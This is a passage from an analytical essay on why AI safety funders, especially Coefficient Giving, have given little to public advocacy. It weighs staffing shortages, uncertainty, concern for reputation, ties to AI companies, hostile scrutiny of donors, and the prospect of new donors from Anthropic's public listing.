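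The shortage may instead be of people. Leicht thinks that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington could absorb a large influx of money, and that most of them think similarly about tactics. Williams noted that more than ten fellowships trained researchers and none trained people to go directly into advocacy. Yet the Frame Fellowship had more than 150 applicants for 11 places. The PauseAI federation, which receives more volunteers than it can take on, described itself in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* as "bottlenecked on funding". Many of these applicants may not have been good enough, but when funders lacked good researchers, they paid to train some, and a funder who wanted advocates could do the same. Williams thought Open Philanthropy seemed receptive to applications for such training, but that is a weaker commitment than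 starting a programme.

Finally, some funders may have concluded that private and technical work achieves more than public campaigning. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help regulators test advanced models. It argued that regulators had the authority to run tests but not the means, and that legal requirements would then produce only "the appearance of safety". If so, a campaign for more requirements would achieve little until somebody built the tests. Coefficient Giving's invitation to AI governance groups, as summarised in *Request for Proposals*, listed research, training, law and international coordination, but not public campaigns, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. This preference is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's belief that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier,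 or with the decision to hire a communications grantmaker.

Coefficient Giving's work on housing is evidence that it had no general objection to advocacy, even by young groups with few achievements. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes its early support for the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more homes. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics already thought that zoning rules made housing more expensive, but hardly any organisers were making policymakers care. Coefficient Giving became the movement's largest backer with a few small grants to advocacy groups and a conference.

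In housing, the experts agreed about which way policy should move. Open Philanthropy thought AI was different because it often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or harm. That uncertainty is a better explanation than a taboo. But campaigning for more apartments is also much less embarrassing for a donor than warning about extinction, so concern for reputation could also explain the difference. Once experts agree on an AI policy, such as mandatory testing of the most powerful models, a funder held back by uncertainty should pay organisers to promote it, while one worried about its reputation should still hesitate.

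Uncertainty about whether advocacy would help or harm, combined with a high bar for funding, fits more of Coefficient Giving's record than any other explanation. Tax law explains some of its caution about lobbying, and concern for its reputation explains some of its caution about conservatives. This is a judgement about one funder, based on incomplete evidence. A list of the advocacy applications it rejected, with its reasons, would be better evidence than all its public grants.

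### An elite-led field

Campos and Schiff trace the cause further back, to how people first described the problem. The early institutes presented AI risk mainly as a technical puzzle, so someone worried about it had little to do unless they were good at computer science. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their issues as social problems, which ordinary people could help with by eating less meat, changing their workplaces or protesting. Campos and Schiff describe an AI safety movement led by an elite, with a few wealthy donors, close ties to the AI companies and hardly any public following.

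They think this deprived the field of several kinds of influence. One is the radical flank effect, in which radical activists' demands make companies or officials more willing to deal with moderates. Researchers still debate the effect, because radicals can also discredit everyone else. Their more practical example is Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with little money, who met employees of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while threatening the companies' public image with advertisements and demonstrations. The pressure gave him something to bargain with, and he used it in the meetings to win specific changes. AI safety groups had plenty of meetings with companies but could apply very little pressure.

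Campos and Schiff's evidence ends around early 2024, before most of the campaigns in the seven cases, and some of their description is now out of date. Candidates no longer ignore AI, and MIRI and PauseAI now provide a radical flank for moderate groups like ARI, although nobody has measured whether it helps them. Other parts of the description still hold. The largest AI safety protest that PauseAI knew of in mid-2026 drew about 300 people, and Coefficient Giving still expected to provide more than half of the year's funding. Campos and Schiff warned that relying on a few donors is dangerous and gave Bankman-Fried as an example. MIRI still faces that danger, since most of its latest fundraising total came from Moskovitz.

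They also thought that friendships and other ties with the companies might make funders reluctant to support anything too hostile to the industry. A commenter on Williams's post noted that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and that Moskovitz had invested in the company, and argued that people tend to want their own and their families' businesses to do well even when they plan to give the money away. Williams doubted that profit played a role. He thought it more likely that some important funders trusted the companies to behave responsibly and so considered lobbying premature. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is hard to explain if he wanted to protect his investment, but general trust in the companies could have influenced many smaller decisions that never became public.

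### Scrutiny of donors as a new reason for silence

The field's opponents now study its donors closely, which gives funders a reason to stay quiet that hardly existed before 2023. In 2025, David Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he accused the field's donors of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. Polls and local votes on data centres suggest that much of the distrust is real, but a list of grants is enough to make the accusation sound plausible, and every new communications grant adds to that list.

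Some published figures are badly misleading. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises a New York Post story about "doomers", which relied on a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. According to the Post, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. That is more than three times the $1.85 billion that Coefficient Giving will have committed to AI by the end of 2026, on the rough count above. Much of the difference is probably because the funder also supports global health and many other causes. The same report put donations to candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

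Grants for journalism are especially easy to attack. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses Tarbell of buying alarming coverage by paying the salaries of reporters at outlets such as NBC News and Bloomberg. The article is hostile and offers little reason to think that anyone dictated the reporters' stories. Still, a funder considering a similar programme has to expect that someone will calculate and publish its grant's cost per article.

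The stakes of public communication rose further in the spring of 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about MIRI's book, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". AI safety groups condemned the attack. Transformer suggested the attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A cautious donor might respond by no longer funding warnings about extinction, but PauseAI could reasonably argue that frightened people need a peaceful way to act.

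The quiet norms came mostly from worry about what the public would do with the message. The newer worry is about who funds it, and donors can address that by anonymously funding groups that campaign publicly. Public First Action spends heavily in public while most of its donors remain anonymous. This protects the donors but somewhat hurts the cause, because critics can truthfully complain about secret money. The safety side is not unusual in using this structure. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Sacks that planned to score politicians on their support for Trump's AI agenda, is also a 501(c)(4).

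Leicht warns that money galvanises opponents when it is highly visible and flows through too few channels, and he wants it to reach a wider range of groups. A wider range of donors would help too. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen noted in November. The likely new donors, who made their fortunes at Anthropic, can make AI safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but opponents already say that the rules these groups want would favour Anthropic.
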